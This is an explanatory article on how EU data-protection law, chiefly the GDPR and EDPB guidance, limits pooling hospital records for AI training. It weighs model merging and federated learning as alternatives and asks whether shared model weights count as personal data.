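# Data-protection limits on pooled AI training, and combining models without sharing data

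## Pooled training, trained models and what leaves each party

Developers usually train an artificial-intelligence (AI) model on data they have gathered in one place. When the data come from several organisations, such as hospitals or banks, or from many people's phones, this is called pooled or centralised training. Data-protection law, duties of secrecy and the limits of the devices can all rule it out. Researchers have therefore developed ways to train without gathering the data. In these methods, a party is an organisation or device that holds data it cannot or may not pass on. Each party trains a model on its own data and hands over that model or something derived from it. A combiner, who may be one of the parties or an outsider, then joins the results.

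### Training and weights

Most current AI models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of small processing units. The strength of each connection between two units is a number called a weight, or parameter. Large models have billions of weights.

Training repeats a short cycle. The software runs a batch of examples through the network, compares the outputs with the right answers and combines the errors into one number, the loss. It then computes the gradient, which shows how fast and in which direction the loss would change if each weight were increased slightly. It uses the gradient to move each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. After many thousands of cycles, the weights hold what the network has learned. Anyone who has the weights and knows the network's layout can run the model without seeing the examples.

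The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers train a model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In fine-tuning, they train the pretrained model further on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as a large collection of radiological images. A hospital that wants its own model would normally download a public pretrained model and fine-tune it.

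### Three hospitals and one joint model

Suppose hospitals A, B and C hold 60,000, 30,000 and 10,000 patient records. All three fine-tune the same public model, and they want one joint model that works for each hospital's patients.

A disease that affects one patient in 2,000 would appear about 30 times in A's records, 15 times in B's and 5 times in C's. Five cases are very few to learn from, and pooling their records would give them 50. Variety matters too, because a model trained on images from only one make of scanner may fail on images from another. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a real case in its *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (European Union, 2025). No single site held enough data to train a system properly on brain tumours, because the tumours differ so much and laboratories prepare and stain tissue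 in such different ways.

Pooling is the straightforward answer. With all 100,000 records in one place, the developer can mix them freely in every training batch, remove duplicates and check one hospital's records against another's. The European Union briefing lists the loss of those cross-checks as a drawback of leaving data where they are. Developers routinely spread a dataset over many machines in a cloud service, but it is still pooled if one developer has access to all of it.

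In mathematical terms, pooled training looks for the weights $w$ that minimise the average loss over all the records. Because A holds 60 per cent of them, B 30 and C 10, that average is

$$L(w) = 0.6\,L_A(w) + 0.3\,L_B(w) + 0.1\,L_C(w),$$

where $L_A(w)$ is the average loss on A's records alone, and so on. Each hospital can compute its own term at home. It is tempting to conclude that the best joint weights are the same weighted average of the three hospitals' separately trained weights. In general they are not. C's records may pin down a particular weight very precisely while A's hardly constrain it, and an average that gives A six times C's influence will then spoil what C has learned.

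Merging means computing one set of weights from several models' weights, and averaging is its simplest form. Suppose one weight in the public model is 0.50, and after fine-tuning it is 0.60 at A, 0.40 at B and 0.90 at C. The differences from the start are +0.10, −0.10 and +0.40. The full list of such differences for a model is its task vector. Averaging by number of records gives 0.57, and the combiner repeats this calculation for every weight in the network. The shared starting model matters because, as Song and Zheng (2026) explain in their survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, it gives each internal unit roughly the same function in every fine-tuned copy. Two networks trained from different random starts may arrange the same knowledge in a different order, so averaging them position by position mixes unrelated things.

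The merged model can be compared with each party's own model or with the model that pooled training would have produced. *When Privacy Hurts Mergeability* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the first comparison to define the merge gap for each task, which is the merged model's loss minus the loss of the model trained for that task. For hospital A, that is $L_A(w_{merged}) - L_A(w_A)$. A merge gap of zero means that the merged model does as well on A's task as A's own model, but pooled training might have given A a much better one.

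### Personal data, processing and controllers

The legal terms come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. Article 4, which Luxembourg's data-protection regulator reproduces in CNPD's *CHAPTER I*, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A person can be identifiable indirectly, through a number, a location or a feature of their body, genes or social position. Deleting the names from A's 60,000 records may therefore leave personal data behind, if a rare diagnosis and a postcode are enough to pick out a patient. Anonymisation is more demanding than deleting names. The glossary in the University of Cambridge's *GDPR* describes it as making the data impossible ever to trace back to the living individual. The definition of personal data looks fairly stable for now. White reported in October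 2026, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that EU governments want to keep it in the Digital Omnibus, a pending package of amendments.

Processing is any operation on personal data, including storing, consulting, combining, transmitting and erasing it. Training a model on patient records is processing even if the records never leave the hospital's server, so local training still needs a legal basis. The controller is whoever decides, alone or with others, why and how the processing happens. Each hospital is the controller of its own patient records, but it is less obvious who controls a joint project.

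### What each hospital would send

The alternatives to pooling differ most usefully in what leaves each party. There are five broad arrangements.

1. Weights only: each hospital sends its final fine-tuned weights, once.
2. Weights plus statistics: each hospital sends its final weights and some figures computed from its records, such as how the inputs to each layer of the network vary together.
3. Weights plus outside data: each hospital sends its final weights, and the combiner uses public scans or synthetic ones (artificial records that imitate real ones) to help join the models.
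4. Repeated updates: each hospital sends changes to the weights over many rounds and gets the newly averaged model back between rounds, which is federated learning.
5. Predictions only: each hospital keeps its model and sends only the model's answers to inputs that the combiner supplies, for example "pneumonia, 87 per cent".

The numbers are labels for what travels and do not rank the arrangements by risk.

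Sending weights only is the strictest version of data-agnostic combination, in which the combiner reads neither the parties' data nor statistics computed from them. Papers usually call this "data-free merging". Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ACE-Merging*, contrast it with data-dependent methods, which need input statistics, and with test-time adaptive methods, which adjust the merged model to the inputs it meets in use. They also show why input statistics are useful. If a layer is treated as a linear function, the best way to merge is to weight each party's contribution by the second-moment matrix of its inputs, a table of how large the inputs are and how they vary together. Hospital C would then count for more on the kinds of input it sees often. Equal averaging is best only if all the parties' matrices are the same and favour no direction over another, a condition real hospitals would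 rarely meet.

Sending weights only once also leaves no chance to correct mistakes. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Federated Learning Methods*, a guide to training with a single upload, point out that if the combiner misses some feature of a party's data, the joint model may fail to recognise cases with that feature. With repeated rounds, the parties can keep adjusting. To make up for having only one round, many of the methods in the guide need a public dataset or have the combiner generate artificial examples.

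The combiner can use the three hospitals' predictions in two ways. It can average their answers to each new question, which makes the three models an ensemble. Song and Zheng note that an ensemble has to run every model, while a merged model takes no more computation to run than one of them. An ensemble also raises a privacy problem, because a new patient's scan would have to be sent to all three hospitals. Alternatively, the hospitals can label a set of public scans once, and the combiner can train a new model on those labels. This is a form of distillation, and the new model can then be used without consulting the hospitals again.

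Some methods mix these arrangements. In *Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation for Knowledge Transfer in Federated Learning* (2026), each party sends summary statistics once and no model. The statistics are sums of numerical features, one sum for each diagnosis or other class. Adding A's, B's and C's totals for pneumonia gives exactly the total that a pooled dataset would have given. The combiner uses these totals to generate a synthetic dataset under differential privacy, a mathematical limit, set by a number called epsilon, on how much any one record can change what is released. The standard version treats class labels as public, so it protects the contents of a patient's scan but not the diagnosis attached to it. This is a serious gap for a hospital, though the paper outlines a way to close it.

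*FLEXOLMO* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) also fits more than one category. It describes a mixture of experts, a model made of several sub-networks and a router that picks which of them handle each piece of input. Each party trains one expert and contributes it with a short list of numbers for the router. That list starts out as an average over documents from the party's private data, so it originates as a statistic even though it is shared as part of the weights. The combiner can also tune the router on public text that resembles the private data, if the parties are willing to identify that text.

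### Why parties hold data back

Papers on these methods tend to group together the reasons for not sharing data. Shi and colleagues, for instance, list American and European privacy law, data-sovereignty rules and intellectual property. A method that addresses one of these reasons may do nothing about another, so they are worth considering separately.

The law may forbid the transfer or attach conditions to it, even if the hospital is willing to share. This depends on whether what leaves the hospital contains personal data and, if so, whether the hospital has a valid ground for sending it.

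Confidentiality and commercial interest can prevent sharing even when data-protection law allows it. Hospital A might have permission to share every record and still refuse, because B competes with it for patients or because a contract with a drug company forbids disclosure. A bank's lending rules or a manufacturer's fault logs may contain hardly any personal data and still be closely guarded. Anonymising the records would not reassure these owners, who need to know whether a rival could learn about their business from the model, and perhaps whether they can withdraw their contribution when a licence ends.

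Training in place also has technical limits. A model with seven billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes however many records it was trained on. Sending it is much easier than sending a hospital's vast archive of scans, but far harder than sending the few megabytes of typed text on a phone, which may also lack the computing power to train such a model. According to the European Union briefing, whether training in place saves communication depends on the size of the model relative to the data.

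Data can be unavailable even when no one has refused to share them. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026), a doctoral thesis, describes a large community that merges fine-tuned models from public repositories, often without access to the data used to train them. Crisostomi estimates that about 30 per cent of the models on one well-known public leaderboard were produced directly by merging. People who wanted to reuse models cheaply thus developed much of the technique. They found it convenient that merging needs no data, but this is weak evidence that it protects anyone's privacy.

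### "No data leaves" and "no personal information leaves"

*Saliency-Aware Model Merging* (2026) presents a method that uses weights alone and concludes that it can combine models "without compromising the privacy of sensitive training data", naming healthcare as a field where this matters. But withholding the training data from the combiner does not show that the combiner, or anyone else who gets hold of the model, could learn nothing about the data from it. Liu, Wei and colleagues take the opposite view, that merging without data is "not inherently privacy-preserving", because the weights themselves derive from private data.

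A task vector carries information about the training records because the gradients that produce it are computed from them. In a single linear layer trained to minimise the squared difference from the right answer, the gradient for one record is the error multiplied by that record's input values. If a hospital fine-tuned that layer on one patient in one step, each row of the resulting task vector would be a scaled copy of that patient's data. With 60,000 patients and many steps, the contributions add up and largely blend together, but they do not disappear. Xu and colleagues rely on this when they estimate the statistics of each party's hidden inputs from the change in its weights. Those statistics describe a whole dataset and no particular patient, but they are still information about the records, and the combiner obtains them without receiving any record.

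Experiments are needed to determine whether a trained model retains information about individuals. Attackers may attempt extraction, which is recovering training data from a model's weights or answers, or membership inference, which is working out whether a given record was in the training data. If a model was trained only on cancer patients, membership inference would be enough to reveal a person's diagnosis. The European Union briefing considers full reconstruction from weights difficult and in most cases perhaps impossible, but it warns against assuming that exchanged weights are anonymous and calls for case-by-case assessment.

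A party can also release a figure computed from personal data that nobody could use to single out a person. For example, hospital A might report that 21,400 of its 60,000 patients are over 70.

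## What data-protection law requires before data can be pooled

Hospital A can share a count of its patients over 70 without exposing anyone, but the 60,000 records behind that count are personal data. Copying them to a server that hospitals B and C also use is processing, so the GDPR applies. The regulation allows pooling if the hospitals meet all of its conditions. Some of these can stop a project, while others mostly add paperwork, delay and engineering work.

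The most detailed guidance for a medical project like this is the European Data Protection Board's (EDPB) *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), a draft for public consultation. Courts need not follow the EDPB's guidance, but the national data-protection regulators who would investigate the hospitals sit on the board and helped write it.

### A legal basis

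Article 6 of the GDPR requires at least one of six legal bases for processing personal data: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a task in the public interest, or legitimate interests. A research project on old patient records has little to do with contracts or emergencies, and few laws currently oblige a hospital to give records to a model developer. In practice, that leaves consent, public interest and legitimate interests.

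To rely on consent, the hospitals would have to contact up to 100,000 people. The EDPB accepts "broad consent" to an area of research, such as brain tumours, when researchers don't yet know the exact studies, provided they follow ethical standards and add safeguards to make up for the vagueness. The hospitals would have to leave out patients who never reply, and if those patients are, for example, older or sicker than the ones who do, the training data will be skewed.

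A hospital can rely on the public-interest basis only if a law gives it the task it is carrying out. In the EDPB's view, private bodies can use this basis too, if the law covers what they do. A private hospital can also rely on legitimate interests, but under Article 6 public authorities cannot do so when carrying out their tasks. If A is public and B is private, they may therefore need different bases for the same project. This is lawful because each controller is responsible for its own processing.

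### The extra condition for health data

Article 9 is harder to satisfy. It prohibits processing health data, genetic data and a few other sensitive categories unless one of its own exceptions applies. Legitimate interest is not one of them, so a private hospital with a good basis under Article 6 may still have no right to use any scans.

The two exceptions that matter most here are explicit consent from patients and EU or national law that authorises the research and lays down specific safeguards. Where no such law covers the purpose, the EDPB directs researchers to explicit consent. Member states can also add conditions for genetic, biometric and health data. Three hospitals in three countries may therefore face three sets of rules, and these differences are the most likely reason for pooling to fail. If C's country requires consent and C cannot get it, C cannot pool its 10,000 records,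 which include five of the 50 cases of the rare disease.

National rules often permit the research, but regulators interpret them differently. CIPL (2026), an industry-backed think tank, complains of "persistent fragmentation in national interpretation". These differences make legal advice more expensive but don't make the project unlawful.

### Purpose, quantity and the research provisions

The patients gave their data to get treatment, and Article 5 of the GDPR bars a controller from reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. But the EDPB reads the GDPR as presuming that further use for scientific research is compatible, so the hospitals can skip the compatibility test. They still need a legal basis, but they can often keep the one that covered the original collection.

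The presumption covers only genuine research. The EDPB proposes six indicators and will presume that a project meeting all of them qualifies. If a project misses some, the people running it have to justify treating it as research. Privately funded projects can qualify, and the GDPR's preamble counts technological development as research. A joint study of tumour images should qualify. A company that wanted the same records to improve its billing software would probably have to argue that this use is compatible with the patient care for which they were collected.

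Article 5 also limits the data to what the purpose needs (data minimisation). The EDPB wants researchers to use anonymised data if that is enough, pseudonymised data if it is not, and directly identifying data only where strictly necessary. Pseudonymised data carry a code in place of the name, and someone holds the key that links codes to names. This complicates pooling, because the developer can check A's records against B's only if both hospitals use the same code for the same person. A trusted office could generate the codes without giving the developer the key, which costs money but is feasible.

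Article 89 makes the research privileges conditional on safeguards. The EDPB's examples include independent or ethical oversight, secure processing environments, confidentiality agreements and limits on further use. With safeguards in place, the hospitals can keep data for longer, and they can refuse to erase it, but only if erasure would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. Deleting one record out of 100,000 before training starts would rarely do that. Article 89 does not supply a legal basis, so a project with good safeguards must still satisfy Articles 6 and 9.

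### Shared responsibility and transfers abroad

If A, B and C decide together what to train and how, they are joint controllers. Article 26 then requires an arrangement that divides up duties such as informing patients and answering their requests, though a patient can still turn to any of the three. A cloud company that only follows their instructions is a processor and needs a different contract. The EDPB expects the participants to document these roles. These requirements don't stop a project, but the three legal departments can take a long time to agree on the terms.

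Chapter V of the GDPR governs transfers outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). A transfer can go ahead if the European Commission has decided that the destination protects data adequately, or if the sender puts safeguards in place, usually standard contract clauses. In April 2026 the EDPB (2026) approved the first European data-protection seal that organisations can also use for transfers. There are also a few narrow exceptions. If none of these options protects the data sufficiently, for instance because the foreign government could demand the records, the transfer is unlawful. The hospitals can usually avoid a transfer by putting the server in the area, as long as nobody logs in from outside it to read the records.

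### The necessity argument

The test for legitimate interest contains the strongest legal argument against pooling. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) applies that test to AI models in three steps.

1. The controller must pursue an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real, as opposed to speculative. The EDPB gives fraud detection as an example.
2. The processing must be necessary for that interest. It must actually serve the purpose, and there must be no less intrusive way of achieving it.
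3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not override the controller's interest.

The third step depends on how sensitive the data are, how many people they cover, what could go wrong and what those people could reasonably expect. Someone who went for a brain scan may not expect a technology company to train a model on it. But the EDPB's draft research guidelines allow controllers to give genuine research considerable weight.

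The argument against pooling arises at the second step. If the hospitals can train separately and combine their models, there seems to be a less intrusive way, which would make the pooled copy unnecessary and therefore unlawful. But the alternative has to work about as well. In November 2026 the EDPB adopted the final version of its general guidance on this legal basis, *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026). Under it, a controller cannot rely on legitimate interest if other, less restrictive means could reasonably achieve the aim "just as effectively". The EDPB used the same phrase about AI models in 2024.

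A footnote to the 2024 opinion quotes a stricter view from Advocate General Poiares Maduro, who advised the EU's Court of Justice in 2008 in a case about Germany's central register of foreign residents. The alternative was local registers, and Maduro thought "it is enough for it to be able to perform adequately", even if the central register was more effective or convenient. That comes close to a rule in favour of leaving data where they are. But an Advocate General's opinion does not bind the Court, which accepted a central register on condition that it held only the necessary data and that centralisation helped the authorities apply the residence rules more effectively. The case also concerned a public authority under an earlier law. "Just as effectively" is therefore the better guide to how regulators would judge the hospitals today.

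The difference between the two standards could decide a case. Suppose a pooled model would find 46 of the next 50 patients with the rare disease. If a merged model would find 45, the hospitals would struggle to show that pooling was necessary. If it would find only 35, it is clearly not as effective, and the hospitals have a good argument that pooling was necessary. Under Maduro's standard, they might still lose if doctors considered 35 out of 50 adequate.

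A merge gap of zero would not answer the legal question, which requires a comparison with pooled training. A controller must be able to demonstrate compliance, which here means showing that combining models falls short. But the hospitals cannot measure a pooled model's accuracy without first pooling the records, so they would have to argue from public datasets, synthetic records or published experiments on similar problems.

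It is also unclear how much less intrusive it is to train a model at each hospital and combine the results. Under the 2024 opinion, regulators should look closely at the amount of personal data, and training at three hospitals uses the same 100,000 records as training in one place. Training at the hospitals does avoid making an extra copy of the records and sharing them with more recipients. Under a stricter rule in the opinion, processing personal data is unnecessary if a model that involves no personal data at all would serve the purpose. A model trained on synthetic records might fall under that rule if the records were anonymous, but models that hospitals train on their own patients' records do not. The EDPB also accepts that technical safeguards can help a controller pass the necessity step. Pooling coded records in a tightly controlled environment might therefore compare well with publishing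 model weights online, depending on what the weights reveal about patients.

Merging is also only one possible alternative. The EDPB notes that the options may differ when the controller deals directly with the people concerned. It cites a 2024 judgment in which the Court of Justice observed that a Dutch tennis association could have asked its members before passing their details to sponsors for payment. A hospital can likewise write to its patients, but a developer that buys a dataset usually cannot contact the people whose data it contains.

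So a workable way of combining models does not by itself make pooling unlawful, but the hospitals have to rule it out as an alternative, which gets harder as the methods improve. This applies beyond legitimate interest, because the public-interest basis and the research exception in Article 9 also require necessity. Consent does not, but data minimisation still applies when processing is based on consent.

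### Training in place under the same rules

Model merging and federated learning avoid some of these conditions but not others. Local training needs both a legal basis and an Article 9 exception, as pooling does.

| Condition | Pooling the records | Training at each hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis (Article 6) | Each hospital needs one to disclose records, and the recipient needs one to use them | Each hospital needs one to train |
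| Health data (Article 9) | Project fails wherever neither law nor explicit consent allows it | The same |
| Purpose (Article 5) | Research presumption, or a compatibility test | The same |
| Minimisation (Article 5) | Hospitals must justify the extra copy | No extra copy, but hospitals still remove fields they do not need |
| Joint responsibility (Article 26) | Arrangement between the hospitals | Probably the same if they plan the training together |
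| Transfers (Chapter V) | Apply to the records if the server or its users are abroad | No transfer of records; for weights, it depends on whether they are personal data |

Hospitals can be jointly responsible even though none sees another's records. The Court of Justice has held that an organisation can be a joint controller without access to the data if it helps decide why and how the data is processed.

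Training in place is most useful when the obstacle is disclosure, whether because of a confidentiality rule that binds the hospital, a transfer ban, or a legal basis that covers only the hospital's own research. It does not help a hospital that has no right to train on its records. That hospital's lack of a legal basis can also affect the others. If a model retains personal data and a different controller uses it, the EDPB expects that controller to have checked that the model was not developed unlawfully. Before using the merged model on its own patients, hospital A may therefore have to ask what legal basis B and C had for training on their records.

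### The European Health Data Space

The EU has also created a lawful route to pooling through the European Health Data Space, Regulation (EU) 2025/327. The regulation sets up public offices called health data access bodies. Researchers and companies apply to these bodies for a permit, and hospitals and other holders must then supply the data. *European Health Data Space (EHDS)*, a private information site, lists training, testing and evaluating algorithms among the permitted uses, and says users may not try to re-identify anyone.

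Under this system the developer of the joint model would apply for a permit and explain why it needs the data, instead of collecting records from A, B and C itself. The access body supplies anonymised data by default, and pseudonymised data if the applicant shows that anonymised data would not be enough. The developer then works on the combined records inside a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system that it can log in to but cannot copy patient data out of. Patients can opt out. The hospitals' legal duty to supply the data solves much of their Article 6 problem, because they can rely on that duty as their legal basis, but the developer still needs a legal basis for its own use.

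The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, also covers cross-border projects. National offices connect through a network called HealthData@EU, and two or more of them can ask the Commission to host data from several countries in one secure environment. The participants that supply the data become joint controllers, and the Commission acts as processor. Access bodies must store and process the personal data in the EU or in a country whose data protection the Commission has found adequate. An applicant from elsewhere qualifies only if its country joins the network or gives EU applicants access on comparable terms.

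Users can download only non-personal data, such as anonymised statistics, from the secure environment. A developer can therefore take out a trained model only if it counts as anonymous. A model whose weights count as personal data has to stay inside, and a diagnostic tool that doctors cannot use elsewhere is of little value. Even non-personal results get special protection when they are sent outside the EU if they could allow re-identification by unusual means, for example because the disease affects very few people.

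None of this is available yet. According to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2025/327* (2025), the regulation generally applies from 26 March 2027, but most of its rules on research use start in March 2029. Genetic data and several other categories follow in 2031, and the provision allowing non-EU countries to join the network applies from 2035. Until the relevant rules apply, the hospitals have to use the ordinary GDPR route or whatever their national law offers.

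### American and Chinese rules

The main American health-privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), makes pooling easier because its privacy rule stops applying once a hospital has de-identified its records. The hospital can do this by removing 18 listed kinds of identifier or by having an expert certify that the risk of identification is very small. These records could still be personal data in Europe, where data counts as personal even if it identifies someone only indirectly. For identifiable records, researchers need each patient's authorisation or a waiver from a review board. The board can grant a waiver only if the research would be impracticable without the waiver and also impracticable without the records, which resembles the European necessity test. Hospitals can also share a "limited data set", which leaves out names but includes dates and postcodes,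 under a data-use agreement.

China's rules mainly restrict pooling when data leaves the country. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 treats medical data as sensitive, and rules from March 2024 set thresholds for exporting it. An organisation that sends sensitive data on fewer than 10,000 people abroad in a year can use a standard contract or certification. From 10,000 people, it needs a security assessment by the national internet regulator. A Chinese hospital the size of A would be far above that threshold, and the government could refuse the transfer. Keeping the server in China avoids the export rules but not the law's other conditions, so a foreign partner has more reason than a domestic one to train the model where the data is held.

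### The proposed change for AI training

In November 2025 the Commission proposed adding AI provisions to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), the package is meant to cut compliance costs and is promoted as saving €5 billion by 2029. Its Article 88c would confirm that controllers can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI systems. A separate provision would add an exception for sensitive data.

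The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, changed their position on this during 2026. In April a Council draft rejected Article 88c (Agence Europe, 2026), although the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor had supported the idea on condition that the law added safeguards. The rule was still missing in June, when Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained that much of the reform had shrunk to explanatory passages and regulators' guidance, which are not binding in the way an article is. The rule was back by early October, and on 21 October the Council announced its negotiating position in *Digital rulebook* (2026). In the full text, document ST 14756/2026, the AI provision is now Article 88bis.

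*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the text in detail. Controllers could process personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. Many developers already do this, but its legality has been disputed. Controllers would still have to balance interests, because that is part of the legal basis the new article refers to. For the same reason, they would still have to show that the processing is necessary, which raises the question of whether combining models would work as well as pooling data. People would have a right to object whatever legal basis the controller used.

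The hospitals would gain very little, because the Council's exception for sensitive data covers only data that end up in a training set incidentally. A developer that finds such data must delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. A project that deliberately collects 100,000 patient records would fall outside the exception and still need explicit consent or a research law. Banks and phone companies would gain more, because their data mostly fall outside Article 9.

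Another new provision, Article 25a, could matter more to a combiner. Under it, pseudonymised data would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people they describe. A combiner without the keys might then receive coded records from A, B and C without having to treat them as personal data. But the exemption would not cover a company working on the hospitals' behalf, and the hospitals, which hold the keys, would still be disclosing personal data.

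Supporters of the reform argue that it would make Europe more competitive. Thomas Byrne, an Irish minister speaking for the Council presidency, promised lower compliance costs and more innovation, White reported. Aura Salla, one of the two members of the European Parliament in charge of the file, believes that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data, according to Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*.

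The most forceful statement of the opposing case is *AI* (2026) by noyb, the privacy group of the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems. It calls the Council's text "digital expropriation" and argues that commercial interests would now generally prevail over users' rights, even for people who were never customers of an AI company and for data that are decades old. The group expects large American companies to benefit most because they have the most data and capital. It also points out that the GDPR already contains the safeguards the Council added, namely the right to object and the duty to take organisational measures.

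On that last point noyb is largely right. Its claim that processing for AI would become lawful automatically is harder to reconcile with Cornelißen's account, in which the controller still has to weigh the interests. The main uncertainty is how regulators and courts would weigh them once the law names AI specifically. *The Digital Omnibus*, from the digital-rights network EDRi, raises this more careful objection, arguing that a special rule could create a presumption that large-scale reuse of data is acceptable.

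Several governments also had doubts. Spain wanted companies to keep justifying their use of real data, Ströbele Romero reported, while Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected that the GDPR should not single out one technology. In Ireland, 64 per cent of 114 senior compliance professionals in financial services opposed the proposal, according to *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026). The sample is small and covers only one industry, but the reform is supposed to help the respondents' employers.

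Accounts differ on Germany's role. Noyb lists Germany among the supporters, but Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council position. Both may be partly right, because the German objections that Rudl describes concern cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment, and Germany had earlier pushed to exempt some organisations from the GDPR altogether.

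The proposed changes to the GDPR are not yet law and still need the Parliament's agreement. A separate part of the Omnibus, which postponed deadlines in the EU's AI Act, took effect in July 2026. Salla and Marina Kaljurand, who has ruled out compromises on data protection, are jointly responsible for the proposal in the Parliament, and in early October they were working through more than 1,500 amendments. The Parliament plans to settle its position in February 2027 and cannot start negotiating with the Council and the Commission until it does.

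## Whether sending a model's weights counts as sharing personal data

A hospital that is not allowed to send its records to a combiner may still be allowed to send a model's weights. This is the main legal advantage of combining models, and it depends on the weights not being personal data. If they are, the hospital needs a legal basis and an Article 9 exception to send them, the transfer rules apply if they cross the border, and patients may have rights over them. European regulators have given different answers on whether weights are personal data.

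### The EDPB's test for an anonymous model

In a 2024 opinion requested by the Irish regulator, the EDPB said that a model trained on personal data can fall within the definition of personal data, and that regulators must judge each model separately.

Some models clearly contain personal data because they are designed to give out information about the people in their training data, such as the EDPB's example of a voice generator fine-tuned on recordings of one person. A diagnostic model has no such purpose, but information about patients may remain "absorbed" in its weights. In the EDPB's view, the weights may still contain personal data even though they look nothing like the original records, because personal data can include information that only software can read, and even inaccurate information that someone infers statistically from the model.

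What matters, then, is whether anyone could get the information out. The EDPB treats a model as anonymous only if two things are both very unlikely ("insignificant", in its wording):

1. that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model;
2. that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident.

The test covers all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. How likely a means is to be used depends on its cost, the time it takes, the available technology, who can access the model and what else those people know. The likelihood of recovering someone's data must also be insignificant for every person in the training data, not just on average. If an attacker could recover the scan of one patient with a rare tumour, hospital A's model would fail the test even if its other 59,999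 patients' data were safe.

The test also covers more than verbatim copying. The EDPB still relies on 2014 guidance under which a dataset may count as anonymous if nobody can single out a person in it, link records about them or infer facts about them. Because membership inference is possible in realistic conditions, the EDPB expects most models to need a thorough evaluation.

The controller has to supply the evidence. The EDPB wants to see the safeguards used in training and the attacks the controller tried, with their results. It warns that passing a test against known attacks proves resistance only to those attacks. It also suggests recording the ratio of training data to weights. A model with seven billion weights has about 117,000 weights for each of A's records and 700,000 for each of C's. This does not show that the model memorised anyone, but the hospitals could hardly argue that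 it was too small to do so. A regulator who is not convinced by the documentation can treat that as a breach of the duty to demonstrate compliance.

### Holding the weights and asking questions

A hospital that offers its model through a website can limit the number of questions, block suspicious ones and filter the answers. These measures may make users less likely to obtain patient data. But the EDPB notes that they may do nothing to stop someone with direct access to the model, and it requires the evaluation to consider such access as well.

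A combiner that receives weights always has direct access to the model. It can run the model as often as it likes without filters and read exact probabilities where a website might show only "pneumonia". It can also subtract the public starting model's weights to isolate what training on A's records changed. The legal threshold is the same for a combiner as for a website user, but the combiner has many more ways to extract personal data, so a model that meets the threshold when offered only through a website may fail it once the hospital sends out the weights.

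The EDPB also accepts that regulators may demand less testing for an internal model that only employees can access than for one that anyone can download. A combiner with a small team, access logs and a strict contract is closer to the first case, but it moves to the second if it later posts the merged model online.

In June 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Spanish data-protection agency applied similar reasoning to federated learning. In a joint briefing, they consider sending weights or gradients less risky than sending the records, but they call for an assessment of every local model exchanged, not just the final model. Local models are more likely to disclose their training data because each has just been trained on a single party's records. An attacker who sees how a model changes over several rounds may learn still more. The briefing describes a technology and is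 not an official policy position, but the British regulator gives much the same advice. In *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), a guest post for the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, the regulator tells organisations to consider what an attacker could learn from a single party's update.

Sending weights once avoids the risk from repeated rounds, but it gives the combiner each hospital's complete model. Bürgler's *Federated Learning* describes cryptographic protocols that can reduce this exposure by revealing only the sum of the parties' updates to the server. These protocols suit plain averaging, but not a merging method that has to compare one hospital's weights with another's before deciding how to join them.

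### The Hamburg authority and its critics

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024), a discussion paper from the data-protection authority of the German state of Hamburg, concludes that large language models store no personal data. This is the most convenient answer for anyone combining models.

These models process text as fragments called tokens, so the name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training adjusts the weights so the model can predict which fragment is likely to come next in a given context. The authority contrasts these fragments with things the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as internet addresses, vehicle identification numbers and exam answers, each of which points to a particular person or their property. A fragment such as "ller" points to nobody, and in the authority's view neither do the learned relationships between fragments.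 Denmark's regulator had reached a similar conclusion in 2023 by comparing a model to a statistical report.

The authority knew that researchers had made fine-tuned models reproduce training data. It replied that some matches could be coincidence, and that an attack takes so much effort, and may be so legally doubtful, that no one is reasonably likely to use it. One research team said its attack cost only $200. The authority objected that this covered 25 million queries but not the experts' time or the work of comparing the answers with nine terabytes of text.

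This reasoning is weak when applied to merging. Hospitals would be sending specialists fine-tuned models, which the authority concedes can reproduce training data. The authority answers a comparison with encryption by noting that no key restores the full training data from a model. That is true, but recovering one patient's data would be enough, and an attacker who already knows something about that patient could recognise it. The point about tokens does not settle much either, because a compressed photograph also consists of pieces that mean nothing separately. A model that classifies brain scans does not work with fragments of words, so the authority would need a separate argument for it.

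Others have objected to the account of the technology. In Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach*, Patrick Hall, who teaches decision sciences at George Washington University, called it "a really idealized interpretation of what happens". Germany's federal data-protection commissioner, the BfDI (2025), said that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, takes a position in between and argues that the answer depends on who writes the inputs and sees the outputs.

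The EDPB adopted its opinion five months after the Hamburg paper, and it expects national regulators to take the utmost account of the opinion. A hospital that relied only on the Hamburg view would take a considerable risk.

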